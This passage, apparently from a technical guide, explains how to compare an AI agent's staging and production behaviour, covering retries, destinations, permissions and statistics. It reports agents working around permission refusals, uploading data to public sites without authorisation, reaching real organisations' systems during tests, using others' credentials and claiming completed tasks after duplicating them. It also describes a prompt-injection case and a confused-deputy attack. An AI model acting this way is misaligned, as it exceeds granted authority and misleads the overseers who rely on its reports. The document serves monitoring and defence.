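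A test service may delete idempotency keys sooner than the production service does. If the example shop's staging payment service deleted them after two minutes, a retry three minutes later would make a second payment in staging but not in production.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A retry that meets neither condition counts as a mistake even if it works. The rule is useful in test runs because a retry that works by luck in staging could cause a duplicate payment in production.

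Without a key, an agent can check whether the action has happened before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that software enforcing this check significantly reduced duplicate actions but could not help when the information it read was out of date. Li measured the effect of this limitation on six frontier models told to do everything exactly once. When an action had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, the models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, a check found no sign of the action, and the models duplicated it in 56% of runs.

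Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had never run. An agent that eventually retries a request that never ran will therefore also retry one that is merely slow, if the delay is long enough, and the action will happen twice. Waiting is reliable only when the delay has a known limit.

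When Li changed the sandbox so that every action accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries that used a new key did.

Prompt wording can affect whether an agent uses the right key. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled a second, invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time. The study used only four synthetic tasks, but its results are a reason to check whether production logs or tool descriptions contain keys that the test versions lack.

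An agent's final message is unlikely to reveal a duplicate, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate. Red Hat, which sells monitoring software for agents, describes an agent that worked in development but created 43 duplicate tickets in production after a call succeeded and its response timed out. For each timed-out payment, the constructed shop should therefore record whether the agent checked first, which key it used and how many refunds the payment service actually made.

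### Retries after a refusal of permission

When a system rejects a request for lack of permission, repeating the request can't supply that permission, so Woo and colleagues treat stopping and telling the user as the correct response. In Kaynar and colleagues' sandbox, however, agents retried the denied call at least twice in 22% of the runs in which a tool denied access.

Some refusals have ordinary causes, such as an expired login or an unconnected account. Aident AI attributes 14.4% of its 910 recorded failures to missing credit, disconnected services or a required acknowledgement of risk. Repeating the request fixes none of these problems, so a single unchanged retry is probably just wasteful.

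A retry that changes the tool, the account or the amount is more worrying, since the agent may be looking for a way round the refusal. Such workarounds can be effective. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions, but when they allowed it in one experiment, for tasks in which the agent lacked access to a file, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They counted the result as a recovery, but in production, an agent that gave itself access to a customer's file would be overriding someone's decision about who may read it.

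Such attempts are a safety signal even when they are rare. If 10 of the constructed agent's 1,000 canary runs each included one attempt to get round a refusal, the mean would rise by only 0.01 requests per run. But any of the ten could end in a payment or disclosure that the shop had forbidden, and the same rate at full production would mean 200 attempts a day. The shop should count these attempts separately and read every trace that contains one. This matters especially for models trained to keep working on long tasks, such as the one OpenAI paused access to.

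### How retries multiply

The model is only one source of retries. Woo and colleagues list several agent frameworks with features for handling tool failures, including a Google plugin that retries up to three times. The tool's own software may also retry, and so may the library it uses to contact other services.

When several layers retry, their attempts multiply. Google describes three software layers above a database, each allowed three retries and therefore four attempts. If the database keeps failing, one action by a user can produce $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ requests to it. With $n$ layers and up to $a_i$ attempts at layer $i$, the maximum is

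$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} a_i.$$

In the constructed shop, the three layers could be the model, the payment tool and the network library. The agent's trace would then show four tool calls, but the payment service could receive up to 64 requests. If the staging version of the payment tool did not retry, the same four calls would produce at most 16 requests. The traces would look identical, although the load on the payment service could be four times as high in production. Google advises against retrying at several layers because the retries multiply. A test may not reveal this problem, since every request may succeed at the first attempt.

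### When test services never fail

Retries account for all of the constructed agent's remaining gap. For each disputed refund, the agent makes an average of 15 first attempts in both environments. It then makes 1 retry in staging and 5 in the canary stage, for totals of 16 and 20 requests.

The agent may be retrying more because more of its calls fail, or because it has become more persistent after each failure. Suppose it always retries until a call succeeds, and each attempt fails with probability $q$, independently of the others. On average, 15 first attempts then lead to

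$$15 \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

retries. A failure rate of 6.25% gives one retry, and a rate of 25% gives five. An agent that responded to every failure in the same way would therefore make four more retries if services failed four times as often. To separate the two explanations, the shop can compare the share of attempts that fail and the share of failures that the agent follows with a retry.

A test service that never fails can't show how an agent responds to failure. An agent that gives up at the first error and one that retries a hundred times would leave identical traces with no retries. Test services that always respond quickly can also hide timeouts. Aident AI reports that its successful calls took 2.5 seconds at the median and 18.4 seconds at the 95th percentile. A test service that always answered in 2.5 seconds would never trigger a ten-second timeout, but services as slow as Aident's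 would trigger it in more than one call in twenty.

Developers can fix this with fault injection, which means making test services fail on purpose. Kaynar and colleagues ran each task once without a fault and once with each suitable kind of fault, and repeated the whole set three times. Each fault began at the first matching call. Temporary faults had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while persistent faults never cleared. Li used pairs of tests in which the agent saw the same timeout whether or not its action had taken effect.

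The constructed shop could simulate failures in staging at the rates found in its production logs, including permission refusals and timeouts after successful payments. If the agent then also made five retries per dispute in staging, the failures would probably explain the gap, and the shop would have no reason to think the agent had become more persistent.

### The order of calls

Two runs can contain the same calls in a different order, and the order can matter. For example, an agent should check the courier's record before it refunds a missing parcel. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) define three measures of an agent's tool-call patterns in *VISTA*. They designed the measures to test whether simulated users make an agent use its tools in varied ways, but developers can adapt them to compare environments.

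One measure uses a transition matrix, which shows how often each tool follows each other tool. For $N$ tools, the entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the agent's next call after tool $i$ is to tool $j$. Lu and colleagues first measure how varied the agent's choices are after each tool, using Shannon entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}.$$

They calculate the transition entropy by dividing each $H_i$ by its maximum, $\log_2 N$, and averaging the results over all tools that the agent followed with at least one further call. The value is 0 if each tool always leads to the same next tool, and 1 if every next tool is equally likely. Their tool-distribution entropy applies the same idea to each tool's share of all calls, regardless of order.

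An agent can behave differently in two environments even when the entropy is the same. Suppose that in staging, the constructed agent follows a courier lookup with a payment 90% of the time and with another lookup 10% of the time. If these shares swapped in production, the entropy would not change. Comparing the two rows directly is more informative. Their total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is $\frac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$. The diagonal of the matrix shows how often each tool follows itself, so it is also a quick place to look for retries. An increase in payments that directly follow payments would need investigation even if everything else matched.

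Trajectory distance compares whole runs. Lu and colleagues write each run as a sequence of pairs, each containing a tool's name and its arguments. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer sequence and average over all pairs of runs with the same user goal:

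$$\text{trajectory distance} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{a<b} \frac{\operatorname{Lev}(s_a, s_b)}{\max(|s_a|, |s_b|)},$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the sequences for two runs and $M$ is the number of pairs. If one constructed run calls the order database, the policy, the courier and the payment service, and another does the same but calls the courier three times, two insertions separate them. The longer run has six calls, so the distance is $2/6$, or about 0.33.

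Arguments such as order numbers differ between customers and can dominate this measure. For Lu and colleagues' shopping agent, the average distance between runs with the same goal was already between 0.92 and 0.97, which leaves little room for a difference between environments to increase it. Replacing each order number with a general label, such as "this customer's order", avoids the problem. Two staging runs of the same task will still differ, so a developer also needs to know the usual distance between runs within each environment. The distance between staging and canary runs suggests a change in the agent's route only if it exceeds that baseline.

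## Destinations: which systems the agent contacts

Two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still reach different systems. A tool that runs code or fetches web pages can contact almost any host, and the trace often doesn't show which one. A developer therefore has to compare the runs' destinations too. A destination is a system the agent contacts, identified by its host or service and, where needed, by the requested operation.

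*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a trace can leave out. The system it describes runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine. It records network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection) from outside the agent, for every program the agent starts. In one task, the agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. It ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a register of academic publications. The trace contained one action, but AgentSpy recorded 35 connections.

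### One name for each destination

Staging and production use different hosts for the same job, so comparing raw host names would make almost every production destination look new. The constructed shop needs a map that gives each staging host and its production counterpart the same name.

| Common name in the constructed example | Staging | Canary stage |
|---|---|---|
| Order database: read an order | Copy with test accounts | Live database |
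| Refund policy: read | Copy of the policy | Live policy page |
| Courier: read a delivery record | Simulated courier | Courier's live service |
| Payment service: make a refund | Stand-in that moves no money | Live payment service |
| Payment service: check a refund | Same stand-in | Live payment service |
| Address-lookup site: look up an address | No counterpart | Outside site, contacted in 3 of 1,000 runs |

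Engineers should write the map before they see the canary results, because afterwards it is tempting to match an awkward new name to a stand-in that does a loosely similar job.

Several hosts may count as one destination, such as when the courier uses a different host for each region. Grouping by owner alone is too broad because cloud companies rent storage to anyone, so an upload to a stranger's storage would look like an upload to the shop's own. It is safer to group by owner and service, and also by account when the service is rented.

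A record of the hosts an agent contacts needs separate entries for reading and writing at the same host. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it without authorisation to a public paste service, a site where anyone can post text. It did this only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. If the record contained only host names, the upload would look the same as reading a page on that site.

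Reading can also disclose data, because the request may contain some. An agent that looks up a customer's address on an outside site gives the site that address. The map covers what the agent asked each system to do, which may be much less than its credentials allowed.

Network logs often identify a system only by its IP address, the number computers use to find each other. These addresses are unreliable identifiers because one service may use dozens of them and change them without notice, while a content delivery network, whose servers pass on pages for many companies, may put unrelated sites behind the same address. If the courier in the constructed example changed its IP address after the staging runs, the logs would seem to show that a new destination had replaced the old one. If the address-lookup site shared an IP address with the shop's policy page, the logs might show no new destination.

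AgentSpy uses its record of network traffic to match each address to a host name. Looking up the addresses weeks later is less reliable, since they may have changed owners.

### Destinations seen only in production

The constructed agent's canary traces contain two names that its staging traces do not. One is the live payment service, which the map matches to the staging stand-in, so it is not a new destination. The other is an address-lookup site that nobody at the shop approved. The agent contacted it in 3 of the 1,000 canary runs, and nothing in staging corresponds to it.

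The explanation may be ordinary. An engineer might have added the site to a live tool without updating the staging version, or customers might have sent incomplete addresses of a kind the tests never included. The traces and network logs together may show whether the model requested the site or a tool's own software contacted it. The shop should read the three traces without waiting for a statistical test of whether 3 runs against none could be chance, because even one contact may have sent a customer's address to an outsider.

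An allow list (a list of permitted hosts) makes this check automatic. AgentSpy raises an alert after a single connection to a host outside the task's list. The method suits the refund agent well because the agent needs only four services.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy's rules, which also cover files and programs, by hiding malicious scripts in the material that agents used. The agents carried out the hidden behaviour in 18 of 50 runs. The rules flagged 14 of these runs and raised no alerts in the other 32. In all four missed runs, the script changed a local setting without contacting anything, so a check of destinations would have missed them too.

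Agents sometimes contact services that nobody asked them to use, even when their results are correct. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent on 77 tasks, three times with each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. In 8 of those 88 (9%), at least one run included unrequested network access. The share of individual runs with such access is between 3% and 9%, depending on whether it occurred in one, two or all three runs of each of the 8 combinations.

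The researchers defined unrequested access broadly. In the bibliography task, they counted a web search the agent made after Crossref returned no clear match, though a careful person might have done the same. The study used one agent program and only test environments, so it cannot show whether such access is more common in production.

### Destinations seen only in tests

Some test-only destinations come from preparing the test. If the staging log covers software installation, it will include download sites that the agent never chose to contact. AgentSpy avoids this by starting to record after the last preparation step and stopping before it collects the results.

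A missing destination can also mean that the agent has stopped making a check. If the example agent contacted the courier in staging but never in the canary stage, it might be refunding missing parcels without looking for evidence of delivery. The shop should investigate destinations that disappear as well as new ones. It should also count blocked attempts, because a production firewall may be blocking a system the agent still tries to contact.

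A fault in an environment can also add a destination. In another OpenAI case that Bühler and colleagues cite, agents building a spreadsheet together were told to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. If this happened in a test, the agents might not contact that site in production, where they could read the files normally.

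### Changed shares of traffic

An agent may contact the same destinations in both environments but in different proportions. Suppose that in staging, the constructed agent's 16 requests per disputed refund include 6 to the order database and 4 to the courier. If all 4 extra requests in the canary stage went to the courier, its share of requests would rise from 25% to 40%. The order database's share would fall from 37.5% to 30%, even though the agent still made 6 requests to it. The shop should report requests per run alongside the shares, or it may mistake a fall in share for a fall in requests.

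Bühler and colleagues combine the shares into one measure of similarity. If $p_a(r)$ is host $r$'s share of the connections in run $a$, the similarity of runs $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_r \min\left(p_a(r),\, p_b(r)\right)}{\sum_r \max\left(p_a(r),\, p_b(r)\right)}.$$

The similarity is 1 if both runs make the same share of their connections to each host, and 0 if they have no host in common. It depends only on these shares, so it is still 1 if one run makes twice as many connections to every host as the other.

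Three runs of the bibliography task with the same model, agent and environment had similarities of 0.67, 0.76 and 0.79. All three runs passed every test, but the third contacted three hosts that the other two did not, including two search engines. Like trajectory distance, this measure therefore needs a baseline from runs within each environment.

### Test runs that reach real systems

A test run that contacts a real outside system can have real consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models' task was to break into an invented target and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the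 company that built the tests had left internet access open. In one test, the invented company had the same name as a live website.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the activity. Anthropic found it by reviewing 141,006 runs, six of which had reached the three organisations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking the test environment would have been much easier, since a single connection from the test machine to an outside server could have revealed the open access. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to review transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

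In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January. The first review had missed it by overlooking a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and used its own model to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as the four. But a scan of transcripts cannot replace network logs, because a transcript may not contain the address of every system that a script contacts, as AgentSpy's recordings showed.

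These incidents do not show how common such failures are elsewhere. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Some tests give agents internet access by design. In one such test by the UK's AI Security Institute, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. For a test of that kind, the developer needs a list of systems that the agent may contact, in addition to knowing that the connection was intended.

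Developers should therefore check the label "test" against network logs. Before the constructed shop starts its staging runs, an engineer should try to reach an outside server that the shop controls, and the attempt should fail. After the runs, the engineer should check the logs for any destination that is not on the map. For invented companies, the shop can use names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet. If a staging run reaches a live system, the shop should not count it as an ordinary test run in the comparison and needs to find out what it changed.

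### New destinations on the open web

An agent that browses the web will contact new sites in production even if its behaviour stays the same. Each question leads to different search results, and many sites are relevant to only one or two questions. Any sample of runs will miss some of these sites, and the next sample will include some of those the first one missed. The developer therefore needs to know how many new sites to expect before treating them as evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed.

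Ecologists have the same problem with rare species. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. The statisticians Good and Toulmin later developed a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

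For an agent, let $\Phi_i$ be the number of destinations that it contacted in exactly $i$ runs. The Good-Toulmin estimate of the number of new destinations in a second sample with the same number of runs is

$$\hat U = \Phi_1 - \Phi_2 + \Phi_3 - \Phi_4 + \cdots$$

Suppose the constructed shop has another agent that answers questions about products by searching the web. In 20 test runs, it contacts 12 sites in one run each, 5 in two runs each and 2 in three runs each. If its behaviour doesn't change, it will contact an estimated $12 - 5 + 2 = 9$ new sites in the next 20 runs. The calculation should leave out the search engine and any other service the agent contacts in every run, because each would add or subtract one depending only on whether the number of runs was odd or even.

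The formula works because the number of rarely seen sites indicates how many the sample has missed. Suppose the number of runs in which the agent contacts a particular site follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with mean $\lambda$ in each sample. The chance that the site is absent from the first sample but present in the second is

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \cdots$$

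The terms on the right are the chances of seeing the site in exactly one, two or three runs of the first sample. Adding them up over all sites gives the expected values of $\Phi_1$, $\Phi_2$ and $\Phi_3$. The observed counts can replace these expected values, so there is no need to know $\lambda$ for any site.

The estimate assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. If the test questions were mostly about kettles and customers ask about everything the shop sells, there may be far more than 9 new sites. Search results can also change between the two samples. The estimate also assumes that the runs are independent, which they would not be if the agent remembered useful sites from earlier runs.

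The second sample should also be no larger than the first. For a sample $t$ times as large, the formula multiplies each $\Phi_i$ by $t^i$. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials (2026)* notes that the estimate performs well up to $t = 1$ but can become unstable beyond it. For 100 further runs in the constructed example, $t = 5$ and the formula predicts $60 - 125 + 250 = 185$ new sites. That is too many, because at the same rate of browsing the agent would make only about 140 visits in total.

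Even with equal samples, the estimate is rough. Eriksson (2026) shows how to calculate its margin of error in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*. When the samples are equal, the variance of the error is approximately the number of different sites already seen plus the estimate, here $19 + 9 = 28$. The standard deviation is about 5.3, so a 95% range runs from 0 to about 19 new sites. The method assumes large samples and treats contacts with different sites as independent. In practice, one search often leads an agent to several sites, which can only increase the error. Eriksson describes calculating reliable ranges for such data as an open problem.

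Finding 9 new sites would therefore be unremarkable, while finding 40 would suggest that the agent's behaviour, its tasks or the web had changed. The shop cannot tell from the total whether the agent should have contacted a particular site, and it would still have to act if one of the 9 received a customer's order history. The estimate also does not explain the refund agent's address-lookup site, because that agent does not browse the web and contacted only mapped services in staging, so there were no rarely seen sites to suggest that others were missing.

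## Credential scope: what the agent is permitted to do

Credential scope is the set of operations and resources that an agent's identity or token permits. It needs its own comparison because a dangerous permission does not appear in a trace until the agent uses it. The constructed refund agent's credentials permit more than its destinations show, and how much more depends on the environment.

### Identities, tokens, roles and delegation

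An agent may have a token as well as the account that serves as its identity. A token is a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to a request to prove what the agent may do. Many tokens expire, and many carry scopes, which are short labels such as "orders: read". A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator can give to many identities at once. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens. OAuth is the main way of authorising agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

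*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "authentication", establishing who sent a request, from "authorization", deciding whether to allow it. A payment service could correctly identify the refund agent and still be wrong to let it pay out £5,000.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) explain in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent can have its own authority or use authority delegated by a user. With delegated authority, the agent acts on the user's behalf, and its permissions depend on the user's. If employees at the constructed shop started the refund agent from their own accounts, it could do more for a manager than for a trainee. A developer who tested it from his own account might give it more access than either employee would.

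### Four sets of operations

Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an operation on a resource, such as reading one order. Limits matter too, so a refund of up to £50 and a larger refund should count as separate operations. A developer can then list four sets:

- **Granted ($G$):** operations that the agent's credentials permit.
- **Used ($U$):** operations that the agent carried out in ordinary runs.
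- **Needed ($N$):** operations that the task requires.
- **Exercised in tests ($T$):** operations that the agent had permission to perform during a test, in a situation where it might have done so.

The last set includes operations that the agent sensibly declined to perform. If a test agent has permission to export customer records and refuses a message asking for them, the test has still covered that permission.

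Staging and production each need a separate list of the granted and used operations, but the needed set should be the same in both if the tasks are comparable. In the table below, $A \setminus B$ means the operations in $A$ but not in $B$.

| Difference | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $G \setminus N$: granted, not needed | The agent has excess authority | Remove the permission |
| $N \setminus G$: needed, not granted | The agent will meet refusals | Grant the permission or pass these cases to a person |
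| $G \setminus U$: granted, not used | The permission is either excess or rarely needed | Check it against the needed set |
| $U \setminus N$: used, not needed | The agent overstepped, or the list of needs is incomplete | Read the traces |
| $U \setminus G$: used, not granted | The agent found other authority, or the list of grants is incomplete | Investigate at once |
| $G_{\text{prod}} \setminus T$: granted in production, not exercised in tests | The agent has untested authority | Test the permission or remove it |
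| $T \setminus G_{\text{prod}}$: exercised in tests, not granted in production | Test results may depend on a permission that production lacks | Repeat the tests without it |

The principle of least privilege is that a system should have only the permissions it needs. Few systems meet it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found excess permissions in 99.8% of them.

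### The constructed agent's two tokens

In staging, the hypothetical refund agent's token lets it read orders and customer records and make refunds of up to £50 through a stand-in payment service. The production token also lets it make refunds of any amount, change customers' addresses and export customer records.

| Operation (constructed example) | Granted in staging | Granted in production | Used in staging | Used in canary stage | Needed | Exercised in tests |
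|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund up to £50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund more than £50 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Up to the price paid | No |
| Change an address | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Export customer records | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The larger refunds need attention first because the agent is already making them. Every staging order cost £50 or less, so the tests did not cover larger claims, such as one for a £400 washing machine. The task requires some refunds above £50, but never more than the customer paid. Unless the token enforces that limit, the agent could turn a £30 refund into £3,000 by adding two zeros.

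No canary run changed an address or exported customer records, so both permissions remain untested. If the agent exported records in an average of one run out of 5,000, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no exports in 1,000 canary runs, but about four exports a day at the shop's full volume of 20,000 daily runs. The agent might also change an address, since in three canary runs it looked up a customer's address on an outside site and could use what it finds to correct the shop's record. Refunds require neither permission, so removing both permissions would be simpler than testing them.

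### Deciding what a task needs

The permissions the refund agent needs are fairly easy to list because the shop has a written refund procedure. The list should be based on that procedure rather than on past runs, which would lead it to permit any improper operations that nobody had stopped and omit legitimate ones that had not yet come up.

Agents with more varied work are harder to restrict. A conventional app does a limited set of jobs, while *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing all possible programs at once. According to the paper, agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task doesn't need. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do.

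*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting permissions separately for each task and requiring explicit authorisation for any further access, instead of letting the agent inherit it from its deployment. Existing tools mostly limit access by session or identity, so *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a classifier that determines permissions from the task's content. For each run, the constructed shop could issue a new token that covers one order and the amount paid for it.

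Narrow permissions have a drawback, because an agent that can only read has to ask before it can fix anything. People may then approve requests without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

### Test credentials that are too broad or too narrow

Test credentials that are too broad hide permission failures that will occur in production. Suppose the constructed shop had run its staging tests with an administrator's token, then given the production agent a token that could not read customer records. The agent would pass in staging and be refused at its first customer lookup in production. No test would have shown whether it would then stop or, as some agents do, try to get access another way.

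Broad credentials can also lead an agent to complete a task in a way that production does not allow. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. If an agent passed its tests with such a tool, the results would be weak evidence of how well it performs without one.

Restricting test credentials is also a safety measure, because a test run may reach real systems by mistake. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two other US agencies recommended in October 2026 that developers use least-privilege access for training and evaluation. They also advised developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

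If an agent has fewer permissions in testing than in production, the test can't show how it will use the extra ones. In the constructed example, the staging token could not export customer records, so the absence of exports in staging is not evidence that the agent would refrain from exporting them when it could. Similarly, a fault in Voroshilov's sandbox kept the agent from reaching ineligible clients, so the agent's behaviour towards them went untested.

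Developers can avoid both errors by giving the test token the same permissions as the production token, but only over test data and stand-in services. An export in staging would then produce a file of invented customers. The stand-ins must also enforce the permissions. If the staging payment service accepts any token, the agent can take actions there that its own token doesn't permit.

Ordinary refund requests give the agent little reason to export anything, so matching the permissions does not ensure that a test exercises them. Some tests should tempt the agent, as Cao, Zeng and colleagues did with their planted shortcuts. A few others should remove a permission the agent needs, to show how it responds to a refusal.

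### Why a list of scopes understates authority

Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority as everything an agent can cause the systems around it to do, directly or through a credential or tool it can reach. This can be much broader than the scopes listed on its token.

Inherited permissions can give an agent excess access. In one example, a coding assistant uses an older type of GitHub token with the single scope "repo". This scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository would take two read-only tools. Roles that contain other roles can also give excess access. The constructed production token might allow exports only because its role includes an old customer-support role whose staff once needed them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*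 (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, names unintended role inheritance as a cause of excess access.

Shared accounts also widen an agent's authority. If the refund agent shared an account with a marketing agent, the account would need the permissions of both, and the logs would not show which agent had used it. The agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published in October 2026, also treat every agent as a separate identity, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

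Agents may also find credentials that nobody meant to give them, such as plain-text keys in configuration files and logs. NIST warned in August 2026 that an agent could use these to widen its access, according to @IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Two environments with identical tokens can therefore give an agent different effective access, for instance if the production server has a live key in an old file and the staging server does not.

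A service may not check whether the caller should be making a particular request. Red Hat illustrates this with a billing agent whose developers gave it access to many customers' accounts because that was the quickest way to get it running. They kept the same credentials in production. The agent picked the wrong account, and the billing service accepted the request and charged that customer $4,000. The example comes from a vendor and names no company, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen. The test and production credentials would have matched, so only comparing them with what the task needed would have revealed the problem.

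The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report of a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for a user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. Whatever the reason the booking system accepted these changes, the assistant could in practice change more than its own user's bookings.

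Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent's actions.

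Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack required access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A reviewer who approved each permission separately could miss the combination. The constructed agent reads customers' records, which are private, and their messages, which are untrusted, so it has all three if it can contact any outside site, such as the address-lookup site.

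### What to check before any run, and what appears only in use

Engineers can find many differences without running the agent. Before the canary stage, they can list the permissions on both tokens, expand each role into individual operations, and compare the two lists with each other and with the operations the agent needs. At the constructed shop, this would have revealed the unlimited refunds, address changes and exports. The engineers should also compare spending limits, expiry times and account names, and search the agent's files for stray keys. To check that each service enforces its permissions, they can send it a request that the token should not allow, using a dummy record so that nobody is harmed if the service accepts it.

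The comparison needs repeating because permissions tend to accumulate. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, a vendor's opinion piece by Kovalsky, attributes this to inherited access, connections to new tools and the convenience of broad permissions. In his example, attackers stole a sales chat agent's tokens in August 2025 and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens had broad access that people rarely reviewed.

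A configuration can also differ from the permissions the running system enforces. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that some systems check permissions only at start-up and then reuse the stored result. If the constructed shop removed the export permission while such a system was running, the configuration would look correct but the agent might still be able to export records.

Comparing the permissions assigned to an agent in each environment will not reveal problems that appear only when it acts, such as using someone else's credentials. OpenAI reports that its auditor agents, which alter tasks and environments to see how a model might misbehave, have found models doing this to complete tasks. Because the auditors were looking for misbehaviour, their findings do not show how common it is in ordinary work.

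The shop can detect this by comparing the identity on every call with the identities it assigned to that run. The evidence should include logs from the identity provider and from the services that receive the calls, since the agent cannot write to those logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder criticises the October 2026 practices for leaving identity and token records out of the monitoring they describe.

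Suppose that in one of the constructed canary runs, the agent reads a customer's record through a warehouse manager's account, using a password from a shared file. The lookup is on the list of permitted operations, and the customer gets the right refund. Comparing operations alone would miss the agent's use of someone else's account, so the shop has to record whose authority the agent used for each operation. It should investigate even a single such run.

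## Telling a real difference from chance

In the constructed example, the refund agent makes 16 requests per disputed refund in staging and 20 in the canary stage. Some gap would appear even if the agent's behaviour had not changed, because agents rarely do a task the same way twice. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares repeated runs of coding agents on the same problem, and the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst success rates across the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread was no smaller when the model's temperature was set to zero, which should make its choices predictable.

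### What counts as one observation

The shop's 500 disputed canary runs contain 10,000 requests, but requests in the same run are not independent. A busy order database, for example, may cause a dozen retries in one run. Runs can also depend on each other. A customer who disputes three parcels may describe all three in the same confusing way, and the agent may need extra lookups each time. According to *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), analysts underestimate the variance when they treat several sessions by one user as independent. The shop can treat each run as one observation if nearly every run has a different customer. If many customers return, it should treat each customer as one observation.

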